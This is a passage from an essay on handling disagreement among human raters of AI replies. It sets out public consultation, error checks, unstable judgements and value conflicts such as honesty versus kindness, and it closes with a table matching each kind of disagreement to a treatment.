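
Asking people about particular cases addresses the conflict more directly, but the answer depends on who takes part. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas, younger raters favoured the empathetic action somewhat more often than raters as a whole. A majority of the public can also harm a minority as easily as a majority of raters can, as in the example of the college assistant and the Pell Grant.

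A consultation could reduce that risk by asking people which replies they would find acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, and what they think would happen to the user after each one. If developers kept the records that Razeghi proposes, the consultation could also ask a panel of ordinary users to review fifty past decisions and say where the company had interpreted its own rule too strictly or too loosely. That seems a better use of people's time than asking whether honesty generally matters more than kindness.

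### Matching the treatment to the disagreement

Most contested comparisons don't need a ruling on values. A developer should first check for missed errors, because a label that depends on one is wrong whatever the raters care about. The developer should then check the wording of the question and repeat the comparison with the same raters, both of which take little effort. Any remaining disagreement is either a difference of taste, which users can settle for themselves, or a value conflict like the one between A and B.

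When judgements of a comparison are unstable, giving that comparison less weight is safer than removing the rater, because filtering out inconsistent raters may also remove people who judge each case on its details.

| Kind of contested comparison | Treatment | Who decides | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error that raters missed | Check the facts and correct the label, whatever the vote | A fact-checker | Argument. Studies show that raters miss errors, but did not test this remedy |
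| Unclear instruction | Define the quality, or ask about each quality separately, then repeat the comparison | The developer | Mostly argument. The mushroom game shows that instructions change choices |
| Unstable judgement | Ask again, and give the comparison little weight if the rater keeps switching | Nobody yet | Argument. Repeated ratings show only that the instability exists |
| Indifference | Drop the comparison or train on it as a tie | Nobody needs to | Experiments, on machine translation |
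| Difference of taste | Let the user set length, format and tone | The user | Experiments show that models can follow stated preferences imperfectly. They did not test real users' satisfaction |
| Genuine value conflict | Look for a reply like C. If there is none, apply a written rule with a minimum of honesty, let the user choose above it, and record the reason | The developer, with public review, then the user | Argument, with indirect support from the mushroom game. The personalisation experiment supports caution about inferred preferences |
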